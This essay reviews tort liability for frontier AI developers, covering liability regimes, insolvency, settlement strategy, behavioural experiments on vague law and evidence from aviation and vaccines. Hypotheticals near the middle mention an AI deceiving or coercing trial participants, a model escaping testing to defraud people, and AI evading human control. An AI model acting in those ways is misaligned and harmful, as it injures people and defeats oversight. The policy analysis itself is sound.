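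Shavell found that negligence reduces the problem, because a firm that takes enough care owes nothing. Ramakrishnan agrees, and writes that a negligence rule would give this developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the two better regimes. His figures support this claim for the advanced regime. If courts are sure to condemn the basic regime, the developer does better with the advanced one as long as it believes courts are more than 60% likely to accept it. But the comprehensive regime costs $200 million, twice what the developer expects to lose if it takes no precautions, so no damages rule can make it worthwhile for a firm with $5 billion. Even if courts plainly required the comprehensive regime, only developers with between $30 billion and $37.5 billion would choose better under negligence than under strict liability.

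Later economists have also questioned whether negligence generally does better than strict liability. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more care, which reverses his ranking. If a firm goes bankrupt, its victims cannot collect the money it spent on safety, so they bear part of that cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, conclude that negligence can be worse than strict liability, equal to it or better. Precautions against AI risks mostly cost money, in salaries, computing and delayed sales, so Shavell's ranking may not hold for developers.

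Some frontier developers or their parent companies now have market values above $1 trillion. A developer would choose the comprehensive regime if it could pay the full $200 billion, or even only $37.5 billion, which is less than 4% of a $1 trillion valuation. But market value mostly reflects profits that investors expect in later years, and a catastrophe would shrink those expectations just when the company had to borrow or sell shares to pay its victims. A parent company may also have put the risky business into a subsidiary with few assets. Shareholders would still lose heavily when the share price fell, whether or not any victim collected, so a very large developer has good reason to avoid a $200 billion disaster.

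Liability deters less when the damage could exceed what a developer can pay. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model, each with a 1% risk of disaster. The disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage under the safer release and $5 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, a developer with less than $1 trillion has no financial reason to prefer the safer release. A developer that could pay $1.5 trillion would give up as much as $5 billion in profit to choose it, even though it reduces expected damage by $40 billion.

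Insolvency can also make a firm more reckless after a disaster. Suppose a developer with $5 billion expects to owe $10 billion for harm it has already done. If it rushes out a new model that earns $20 billion, it survives. If the new model injures more people, the developer is no worse off, because it was already going to lose everything. Ramakrishnan, using a term from finance, calls this gambling for resurrection. He adds that the temptation is weaker under a negligence rule, since the jury in the first case may hear about the second.

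### Delay, discounting and the race

A chatbot can do harm within weeks of its release, but its developer would pay any damages much later. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the time between filing a tort claim and a final judgment is often several years or even decades. A firm that earns a return of r a year can cover damages of D due in t years by setting aside D/(1 + r)^t today. At a 10% return, $1 billion in damages costs $621 million today if due in five years and $386 million if due in ten. At 20%, which is closer to what investors expect from a young company, the figures are $402 million and $162 million.

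Discounting can change a decision about safety. Suppose that six more months of testing would cost a developer $300 million in lost profit and lower its chance of owing $2 billion by 20 percentage points. The testing would save $400 million in expected damages, so a developer that had to pay damages immediately would test. But if payment is five years away and the developer can earn 10% a year on its money, the saving is worth only $248 million today, and the developer would release the model without the extra testing.

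Lawyers' fees, document requests and bad publicity, however, begin soon after a lawsuit is filed. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the prospect of a long lawsuit can itself make a company more careful. Where state law allows interest to build up before judgment, that interest also offsets part of the discount on delayed damages.

The gain from being first may far exceed all of these sums. If an early release raises a developer's chance of dominating a $500 billion market by one percentage point, it adds $5 billion in expected value. If 50 families each won $20 million five years later, the total would be $1 billion, or $621 million when discounted at 10% a year. The numbers are invented, but they show why damages that would ruin an ordinary business could have little effect on developers competing for a very large market.

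Several complaints against OpenAI describe such a race. According to Ramakrishnan, they allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day, and that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager, OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health. Even if the allegations are true, they are weak evidence of how developers respond to liability, because OpenAI may not have expected suits of this kind when it launched the model. Megan Garcia filed her suit against Character Technologies five months after the launch.

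If every developer expected to pay for the harm it caused, a careful one would be at less of a disadvantage against its rivals. But a start-up with few assets has less to lose from a judgment than an established company does, so it can move faster. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices may spread by weakening its competitors' reasons to be careful. Tort law does little to address that kind of influence. If one lab releases a model and another rushes out its own in response, people harmed by the second lab's product have no plausible claim against the first.

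### Growing before the law arrives

Delay also gives a company time to change the law. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes businesses whose success depends partly on getting the law changed. These companies enter a market where the rules are unclear or unfavourable, grow "too big to ban", and then call on their users for political support.

Uber is the main example in Barry and Pollman's 2016 draft. Most cities required taxis to have a special licence, and Uber started its service without settling whether the rule applied to it. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed restrictions on the company in 2015, according to the draft, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car and directed anyone who pressed it to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. According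 to Oxford Law Blogs (2017), two fantasy sports sites, DraftKings and FanDuel, paid millions of dollars to settle investigations while their users helped to secure laws that let them operate.

The strategy can also fail completely. Napster, the music-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both went bankrupt after losing in court. Investors may accept that danger because they can lose only what they put in. If a company has a 90% chance of being destroyed in court but otherwise returns thirty times an investor's money, a $10 million investment returns $30 million on average. Investors can therefore find the risk attractive even when they judge the odds correctly. In an interview for The Regulatory Review, *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2023), Pollman said that start-ups and their venture capitalists may be inclined to take on legal uncertainty when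 the business opportunity is large.

Uber faced bans and licensing rules, which no longer apply once a city repeals them, whereas AI developers face claims over harm that has already happened. A family whose child has died already has a claim, and a rule that favors developers in future cases does not normally cancel it. Congress can cancel existing claims, however. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which shields gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, required courts to dismiss suits that were already under way.

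Judges can also take into account how widely people rely on an activity. When they decide whether a defendant owes a duty of care, they sometimes consider how liability would affect the community. Partly for this reason, the California Supreme Court refused in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023) to make employers liable to workers' families for COVID-19 that the workers caught on the job and brought home. The more hospitals, schools and businesses depend on a model, the stronger its developer's argument that large damages would harm the public. A developer that expects this argument to work has a reason to expand before the leading cases reach the higher courts.

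### Choosing which cases to settle

Most viable tort claims end in settlement, so courts make new law slowly. The cases that do reach a decision may also be unrepresentative. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter contrasted "repeat players", such as insurers and large companies, with "one-shotters", who may go to court only once in their lives. A one-shotter cares about the result of her own case, while a repeat player also cares about the rule the case sets. A repeat player can therefore settle the cases likely to produce an unfavorable rule and fight those likely to produce a favorable one.

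Suppose a developer faces 50 more cases like the one now before an appeals court. While the law is unsettled, the developer expects to pay $4 million in each. Losing the appeal would raise that to $8 million, and winning would lower it to $1 million. If the developer has a 60% chance of losing, letting the court decide adds $60 million to what it expects to pay in the other 50 cases, so it should offer the plaintiff far more than her claim is worth if she settles before the ruling. If its chance of losing is only 30%, letting the court decide cuts the expected total by $45 million, and it has good reason to continue the appeal. The plaintiff gains nothing from a precedent that helps strangers, so she will usually accept a generous offer.

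If developers behave this way, published decisions will come mostly from cases with weak facts for the plaintiff, and the law will look more favorable to developers than it would if courts decided a random sample. The cases with the strongest facts for plaintiffs will set no precedent. Yale law professor Owen Fiss objected to settlement more broadly in *Against Settlement* (1984), arguing that courts exist to interpret the law for everyone as well as to resolve disputes, and that a poorer party may settle because she needs money immediately or cannot afford to continue.

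The Garcia case fits this theory only in part. Google and Character Technologies settled with a sympathetic plaintiff before any appeals court could rule. But Character Technologies had earlier asked for an immediate appeal, which a company trying to avoid precedent would not normally do. It may have expected to win on free speech grounds, then settled because the judge's refusal meant it would have to face a jury before it could appeal. A wish to end painful publicity would explain the settlement equally well.

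Some plaintiffs and their lawyers also have interests beyond a single case. The lawyers who lead the coordinated cases against OpenAI represent many families, and a favourable ruling raises the value of all their claims. State attorneys general and nonprofit groups may want a public judgment more than money. A developer that pays a premium to avoid a ruling also attracts new claims. Because it still pays for the harm in the cases it settles, selective settlement weakens deterrence mainly by keeping the legal standard vague and evidence about the developer's conduct out of open court.

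### When knowledge becomes evidence

When a developer studies how its product hurts people, its findings can help plaintiffs prove what caused an injury. They can also show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead a jury to add punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that liability therefore discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. The same has happened with toxic chemicals, but he considers it worse in AI, because the developers hold most of the expertise and society depends on them to discover the risks. Regulators require drug and car makers to test their products, but frontier developers have faced little comparable pressure.

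The incentive affects how a company releases a model as well as how it studies one. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs can show that an attacker used the model. If it publishes the weights, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Because victims must prove causation, the developer is less likely to be held liable if it chooses the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence partly corrects this because a jury may find the choice to publish careless, whereas under strict liability the developer's care is irrelevant and only the missing proof of causation matters.

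Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, take the opposite view, that thorough safety documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure. In a negligence case, a company relies on its records to prove that it took reasonable care. Following common practice is not enough to prove this. In 1932 a US court held a tugboat's owner liable for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues also cite research in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can reduce its liability. They argue that strict rules on documenting aviation software have made liability more predictable without stopping innovation.

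Regulators in the nuclear and aviation industries require operators to keep records, so an operator cannot gain by having none. These examples therefore show that documentation is useful to firms that must keep it, but not that a firm would choose to keep it.

The two arguments also concern different documents. A record that a company ran a recognised test and fixed what it found is good evidence for the defence, and OpenAI cited its testing this way in the Raine case. A memo suggesting that a profitable feature may be making some users more delusional, when there is no agreed remedy, helps the plaintiff. Google employees' research on the dangers of chatbots was used this way in Garcia's case. Liability is therefore likely to encourage tests for problems that a developer knows how to fix and discourage open-ended research into those it does not. Ramakrishnan worries most about problems that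 developers do not know how to fix, which include AI systems evading human control.

Lawsuits can also make a company's internal decisions public, because plaintiffs have to investigate those decisions to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which the resulting damage to a company's reputation deterred misconduct better than the money it had to pay. A company can limit that damage by settling early or by writing less down.

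### The dispute over remedies

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would fix these weaknesses by making liability much stronger. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability for frontier developers. It also proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that a developer pays for the risk of a catastrophe while it still has the money. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

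Those punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. US courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court wrote that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil acknowledges both obstacles. State courts or legislatures could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they could not change the constitutional limit.

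For punitive damages to deter, near misses must also be common. In Weil's example, the developer bears the full $2 billion risk only if a near miss is certain to happen and reach court. If one deployment in ten led to a near miss, the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times what a developer could insure, but with ten near misses they can cover only ten times that amount. Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. A reply in the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* concedes this and suggests larger awards where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

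Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can lead firms to take better care if insurers can observe how careful they are, but may shut out firms with few assets.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, and he and Weil disagree about what it covers. Weil observes that when a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether she was speeding or drunk, but never whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to ask AI developers only whether they followed established safety practices, even though nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for better methods, or to wait. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held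 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no developer that had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. That evidence is thin, because few cases have gone far enough to test how a court would treat such a defence.

Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about benefits that developers cannot charge for. A model that finds software flaws may help some attackers but more defenders. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would make the developer pay for the attacks without rewarding it for the defence, and so discourage a useful release. Weil would subsidise such benefits and still hold developers liable for the harm. That is tidier in theory, but a government would have to subsidise the right benefits at about the right time.

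Neither Weil nor Ramakrishnan wants to rely on courts alone. Weil writes that companies change their behaviour when they expect to be held liable, and that litigation may be too slow to create that expectation, so he wants legislatures to settle the liability rules in advance. Ramakrishnan wants regulation before harm occurs, with independent experts who can check that developers are investigating and reducing their risks. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature, but he now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. Weil objects that regulators know less than developers and cannot write rules for a safety problem that nobody has solved. This objection is stronger against rules that prescribe particular safeguards than against a duty to investigate risks, which a regulator could enforce without knowing how to solve the problem.

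Dean Ball, a policy researcher, thinks tort law suits many harms from the use of AI but not the governance of frontier development. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose providers are not liable when customers use them to commit crimes. He fears that juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back in a competition with China in which "every month matters". He accepts that a developer should be liable if its own model escapes during testing and defrauds people. Weil's comparison of AI with guns suggests a reply to Ball's point about misuse. Weil writes that nobody can build a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are already building safeguards that separate good uses from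 bad.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) summarises his reasons as follows: social norms about AI are still forming, judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently, and a patchwork of state rules would burden smaller developers most. Weil replies that disagreement about the risks favours liability, because regulators need to agree on a danger beforehand, while courts can wait for an actual injury. He adds that basic tort principles vary little between states, and that strict liability prescribes no precautions that could vary between them. Frazier's concern about differing state rules has more force for negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could differ as much over liability for AI misuse as they have over gun makers'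 liability for mass shootings.

Ball's alternative is voluntary private certification. Government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over misuse by its customers, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball suggested that AI systems could negotiate contracts dividing the risk between a developer and each business customer. He acknowledged that such contracts would probably not cover catastrophes, and that liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent them. A reader replied that an injured bystander has signed no contract, and that leaving her to bear the loss is also a policy choice.

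Certification would answer that objection only if the standards were strict, since they would replace the bystander's claim for ordinary carelessness. Developers could choose among competing certifiers, which gives each certifier a reason to be lenient. As a safeguard, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence. But every developer the certifier had approved would then lose its immunity, including the careful ones, so officials might hesitate to revoke the licence.

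## Experiments on obeying unclear law

Several researchers have found that people respond differently to uncertainty about being caught than to uncertainty about losing in court, even when the expected penalty is the same. Economists usually calculate that expected penalty by multiplying the penalty by the chance that the violation is detected and the chance that a court then finds against the violator. Under this model, a company that is certain to face a $10 million suit and has even odds of losing should behave like one that has an even chance of facing the suit and is certain to lose, since each expects to pay $5 million.

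### Vague rules and clear rules that often go unenforced

Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, surveyed several hundred students in Israel and the United States. Each student read one version of a hypothetical scenario and answered questions about complying with the law. The expected penalty was the same in every version, but in some the uncertainty came from an imprecise law, and in others from imperfect enforcement of a clear one. The students were less likely to comply when the law was imprecise.

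This result ranks two kinds of doubt, so it does not show that people obey a vague law less than a clear law that the authorities always enforce. The students also had nothing at stake, so the survey measured only what they said they would do.

One explanation is that a vague rule lets people read the law in their own favour. Someone told to take "reasonable care" can take very little and sincerely believe that it is enough, whereas a driver doing 86 miles an hour past a 70 sign knows that she is speeding. Feldman told the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that he studies how people interpret legal rules to serve their interests while still thinking of themselves as ethical. *Behavioral Equity* (Feldman and Smith, 2013) connects this habit to motivated reasoning, in which people start from the conclusion they want and then find grounds for it, and argues that much bad conduct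 comes from people who don't notice that they are breaking a rule.

*Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) reports a similar result with real money. In the main experiment, 1,620 Americans moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finish line. Each began with £1.00 and lost 5 pence a second until they finished. The instructions said that the rule was to wait until the light turned green, and that nobody would punish violations. For some participants the light went straight from red to green after 12 seconds. For others it turned yellow after 9 seconds, and the rule did not mention a yellow light.

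When there was no yellow light, 58% of participants waited for green, compared with 39% when there was one. The share who moved on red did not change, so the whole difference came from people who would probably have waited if the rule had clearly covered their case. In a second study, participants disapproved less of moving early when the light was yellow.

Some participants also saw an earlier player's recorded moves during the task. When the rule was clear but the earlier player broke it by moving after 9 seconds, compliance fell to 39%, the same as with the yellow light alone. Compliance fell no further when participants saw both the yellow light and the rule-breaking player. Molleman and colleagues conclude that many people comply until they find one convenient excuse. A frontier developer could find that excuse in a rival's conduct, even where the law is fairly clear.

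This experiment had no penalties, so it measured the temptation to exploit a vague rule without the fear of punishment that might restrain it. The legal scholar Dru Stevenson thinks the fear is stronger. In *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence* (2004), he argues that people "play it safe" when they are unsure what the law forbids or how severely it punishes. He limits the argument to criminal law, where he thinks excessive caution does little harm because few crimes resemble useful activities. That reasoning does not apply easily to AI, where the legally doubtful conduct includes releasing products that many people find useful.

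### Doubt about detection and the size of the penalty

The evidence that uncertainty makes people cautious is stronger when they know the rule but not what will happen if they break it. Most people dislike gambling on unknown odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. In the standard example, a person can bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls, or from an urn with an unknown mix of the two colors. If every mix is equally likely, the two bets are worth the same, but people prefer the first and will pay to have it instead of the second.

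*The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (Baker, Harel and Kugler, 2004) tested whether a dislike of uncertainty deters violations. 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem were given 40 shekels each (about $8). In each of 27 rounds, a student could keep that sum or take another 30 shekels and risk "being caught" and paying a fine. At the end, the computer picked two rounds at random, and the students won or lost real money based on their choices in those rounds.

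The researchers varied what the students knew without changing the average fine or the average chance of detection. In one version, a student faced a 30% chance of a 50-shekel fine. In another, the chance was either 20% or 40% and the fine either 40 or 60 shekels, with equal odds. In a third, the possibilities were the same but the students did not know the odds. The table shows how often they took the extra money, out of 132 choices for each combination.

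| Chance of detection | Known fine | Two possible fines, equal odds | Two possible fines, odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 75 | 53 | 49 |
| Two possible chances, equal odds | 60 | 44 | 38 |
| Two possible chances, odds unknown | 52 | 44 | 31 |

Taking the money always had the higher expected payoff, so a risk-neutral firm would have taken it every time. The students took it in more than half of the choices when they knew both the fine and the chance of detection, but in fewer than a quarter when both were most uncertain. One of the three researchers had predicted the opposite. Baker and colleagues suggest that making punitive damages more predictable could weaken deterrence even if the average award stayed the same. They call their conclusions tentative because the experiment was small and barely described the wrong the students were committing.

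Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, studied speeding. They showed 1,147 American drivers three 15-second videos of a car exceeding a 70-mile-an-hour limit in different traffic. The speedometer read 76, 82 or 86, and they told each driver either that police patrols had been cut or that they were about to increase. After each video, the drivers estimated the chance of a ticket, rated how sure they were of that estimate on a six-point scale, and gave the chance that they would drive at least as fast themselves.

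Drivers put their own chance of speeding 2.5 percentage points lower for each step towards "very unsure". The effect was strongest when they put the chance of a ticket at 18% or less, the lowest third of estimates. Their stated chance of speeding then fell by 3.4 points per step, compared with about 0.9 points for higher estimates. In Barnum and Nagin's figures, the effect shrinks almost to zero at higher risks, although they describe it as reversing.

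The pattern makes sense near the ends of the scale. If someone thinks the chance of a ticket is about 5%, the true figure can't be much lower but could be far higher, so doubt is a reason for caution. If they think it is about 95%, the true figure could be far lower, so doubt is a reason to hope they'll avoid a ticket. Barnum and Nagin cite a tax experiment by Casey and Scholz that did find a reversal. Vague information about the risk of detection reduced cheating when the risk was around 10% and increased it when the risk was around 90%.

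The driver study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiment with fines. The researchers randomly assigned the speeds and the news about policing, but they measured the drivers' uncertainty rather than assigning it. Comparing each driver's answers across the three videos removes fixed differences in personality, though something else about a video could have made a driver both less certain and less willing to speed. An earlier study that Barnum and Nagin discuss found no significant deterrent effect of ambiguity.

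### Which experiments resemble an AI developer's position

The surveys of students and drivers are compatible. Feldman and Teichman compared doubt about the rule with doubt about its enforcement. Barnum and Nagin's drivers all knew the speed limit, so the videos gave them no reason to believe that speeding was legal. They differed only in how confidently they could guess the chance of a ticket. The same person could exploit a vague rule and also slow down on a road where she did not know how often the police patrolled.

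When it comes to injuries from chatbots, an AI developer is more like Feldman and Teichman's students who faced an imprecise law. After a death that draws publicity, the family may have the full chat logs and a lawyer willing to sue, so the developer can't count on escaping notice. The developer is much less sure whether a court will call the chatbot a product, accept a free-speech defence or find that the chatbot caused the death. A team that wants to release a model on time can tell itself that its safeguards are reasonable, and no court has yet ruled that they aren't.

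Detection matters more where outsiders can't easily see what a developer did. Authors may never learn that a company copied their books for training, and cyberattack victims may not know whose model was used. The driver study suggests that a small chance of being caught restrains people more when they can't estimate it well. The law is often vague in these cases too, which tends to have the opposite effect, and none of these experiments measured which effect is stronger.

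Developers also don't know how much a jury might award. The experiment with fines is the closest match to this uncertainty, and it suggests that developers would be more cautious. But the students in that experiment knew they would owe something if caught, whereas a developer may hope to owe nothing. Where the main question is whether the developer has broken any rule, the experiments give more reason to expect developers to read the law in their own favour than to take extra care.

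### When large penalties make punishers hesitate

The penalty can also affect the people who impose it. In *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015) paired participants in a laboratory. One member of each pair could take money meant for charity, and in some conditions the money might also disappear by chance. The other, acting as judge, saw only that the money was gone and decided whether to impose a fine. The judge could therefore be unsure what had happened, but the rule was clear.

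In their model, a judge dislikes both punishing the innocent and letting the guilty go. The judge imposes a fine F if

(chance of innocence) × αF ≤ (chance of guilt) × A

where A is the amount taken and α measures how much the judge minds punishing an innocent person. Suppose that half the participants take $10, and that the money disappears by chance in half of the other pairs. Of every 100 pairs, 75 lose the money, and in 25 of those nobody took it. The chance of innocence is then one third. A judge with α equal to 1 will impose a fine of up to $20, but would rather let everyone go than impose one of $30. If the money never disappears by chance, the judge runs no risk of punishing the innocent, and the size of the fine makes no difference.

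Larger fines made judges significantly less willing to punish, but only when the money could disappear by chance. That reluctance weakened the larger fines' deterrent effect. Uncertainty about the facts also increased taking, because participants who left the money alone could still be fined.

In a similar experiment, Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, found that the quality of the evidence affected punishment but the size of the penalty did not. The two results conflict, so the hesitation may depend on details of the experimental design.

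If jurors hesitate in this way, their hesitation should matter most in cases where causation is doubtful, such as suicides. But civil jurors can usually choose the amount of damages, whereas the laboratory judges could only accept or reject a fixed fine. A doubtful jury could find the developer liable and award less. It also needs only to think the claim more likely true than not, so it can find a developer liable more easily than a criminal jury can convict. Very large awards meant to deter catastrophes, such as the ones Weil proposes, would give jurors more reason to hesitate.

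### How far a company can rely on its lawyers

A company can ask its lawyers how likely a court is to rule against it under a vague rule, which should leave less room for wishful thinking. The value of their answer depends on how well lawyers predict courts. In *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?*, Belitz, Engert and Michl asked 215 law students to predict court decisions in four cases. As their model implied, the estimates varied widely, and students tended to predict a win for the party they thought should win.

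Belitz and colleagues do not consider this a bias. A lawyer who can't be sure which standard a judge will apply has good reason to treat her own reading as evidence of the judge's. But competent lawyers will then disagree, and a company that consults several can adopt the most convenient opinion. Practising lawyers can check their instincts against past rulings more easily than students can, though this helps less with AI because so few rulings exist. In-house lawyers who believe in their company's product may sincerely overestimate its chances in court.

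Even when people know the odds, uncertain law might influence them less than certain law. In *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, Feldman and Lifshitz (2011) asked a representative panel of Israelis to choose between hiring a salaried employee and using a contractor, when avoiding the status of employer brought a legal benefit. The average preference score for an employee was 47 if the benefit was certain and about 59 if it was uncertain, whether or not the researchers gave the odds. When they then asked people to disregard the benefit, the score rose to 73 in the group with the certain benefit but only to between 61 and 63 in the other groups, which had apparently given the benefit little weight.

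Feldman and Lifshitz infer that experienced litigants with legal advice would also give too little weight to uncertain law. That inference goes further than their evidence, because the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the law offered them a benefit rather than threatening a penalty. A company that loses money by ignoring legal risk has a stronger reason to correct the mistake.

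### From individuals to companies

None of these experiments observed managers and lawyers making a decision together. Experiments with students and drivers can show that people respond differently to legal doubts that look equivalent in theory, and the games with real money show that these differences persist when people have money at stake. But they can't show how much testing a developer would skip before releasing a model worth billions. The participants also had no shareholders or insurers to satisfy, and they couldn't settle a claim or lobby for a better rule.

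Feldman and Smith distinguish people who break rules without noticing from those who evade them deliberately. They think vague law makes the first group behave worse but can restrain the second, who might exploit gaps in a precise rule but can't be sure how a court will later judge them under a vague one. An AI developer may have both kinds of people. Its lawyers may weigh the danger of a broad standard and advise caution, while a product team that thinks of itself as responsible persuades itself that its safeguards are good enough. Vague law is then more likely to encourage risk in the many small design choices that lawyers never review than in a major release that they examine closely.

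## Statistical studies and surveys from other industries

Economists have measured what companies, doctors and investors did when liability law changed. Unlike the people in the experiments, these groups had lawyers and competitors, and they had a lot of money at stake. But most of these studies concern the amount of liability, which is what a defendant should expect to pay on average. Fewer address uncertainty, which is how widely the possible results spread around that average.

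The studies also measure whether liability makes products safer, reduces the number on sale, or reduces research into new ones, and people often confuse these outcomes. Withdrawing a risky product, for instance, makes the public safer only if customers don't switch to something worse.

### Safer products

Liability may add little to safety where other pressures are strong. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out that firms lose sales if their products hurt customers, and that regulators often set safety rules. They cite studies of several widely sold products that support this view. Both pressures are probably weaker for chatbots, because users can't easily compare the risks and no US regulator has to approve a model before release. Liability could therefore matter more for AI than for cars.

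Liability can also change how much care the user takes. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. The bar immediately applied to about 65% of the fleet. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared accidents in older and younger planes before and after the law, allowing for differences in age and model. The makers had designed the older planes long before the law, so any sudden change in their accidents had to come from owners and pilots.

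The chance of a plane accident fell by about 11% when owners lost the right to sue the manufacturer. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) gives a final estimate of 13.6%. Owners retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night. Helland and Tabarrok conclude that the right to sue had made pilots less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. When they compared only planes aged 17 and 19, the fall was about 15% but not statistically significant.

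The planes' designs were already fixed, so the study can't show whether makers design safer planes when they are liable. Its result also depends on pilots having a lot of control over the risk. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files has some control over the risk, but a teenager in distress has much less, and a stranger whom a chatbot user attacks has none.

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied people who provide a risky service, medical care, in the US military health system. Active-duty patients treated at military hospitals cannot sue for negligent care, but their family members treated at the same hospitals can, as can any patient treated at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber compared these groups and also examined closures of hospitals on military bases, which forced patients to get their care elsewhere.

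In a study of military health care, Frakes and Gruber found that spending on hospital stays was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the difference came from fewer diagnostic tests, according to the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. The extra care given when patients could sue looks like overcompliance, since it cost money and did not detectably help anyone. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive". Military doctors may also respond less to lawsuits than private doctors do, because the government pays the damages when a patient wins a suit over care at a military hospital.

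### Fewer products

Small aircraft show how a shrinking market can make an activity more dangerous. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to this increase. Owners kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

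This argument is weakest on why sales fell. *A Policy Investigation of Product Liability* (1993) mentions several possible causes, but the most common explanation was the "escalation and unpredictability" of liability costs, which combines the amount of liability with uncertainty about it. The recovery after 1994 supports the liability explanation. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, according to figures that Helland and Tabarrok cite, and Cessna resumed making small planes. But the economy was also growing strongly in the late 1990s, which would have helped sales under any liability rule.

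A similar substitution could happen with AI. If the largest developers withdrew companion chatbots for fear of lawsuits, some users would move to small companies with few assets, or to models they run on their own computers.

In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court said that injured people filed nine suits against makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers stopped producing the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. The price of a dose rose from less than a dollar in the early 1980s to $11.40 in 1986, and Lederle attributed about $8 of that to liability.

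Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which requires most injured people to claim first from a fund financed by a tax on vaccines. This history has no comparison group. Public alarm about the whooping cough vaccine grew alongside the lawsuits, and companies had other reasons to leave a low-profit business. The amount of liability and the uncertainty were both high, because the potential damages were enormous and scientists disagreed about whether the vaccine caused brain damage.

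The economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made existing vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 law. She found that they were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines, as Galasso and Luo (2019) note in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* That figure combines all three policies, and the other two increased demand for vaccines rather than limiting liability.

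### Less innovation

Moderate liability seems to encourage research. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, measuring each firm's liability by its spending on liability insurance. At the average level, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%. The effect was positive when insurance costs were low or moderate, but negative when they were very high.

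This pattern makes economic sense. A firm that expects to pay for injuries saves money by inventing a safer design, but if the damages are large enough, it is better off leaving the market. The effect was stronger for research into products than for research into manufacturing methods, which fits the period, when courts were increasingly holding firms liable for defective designs.

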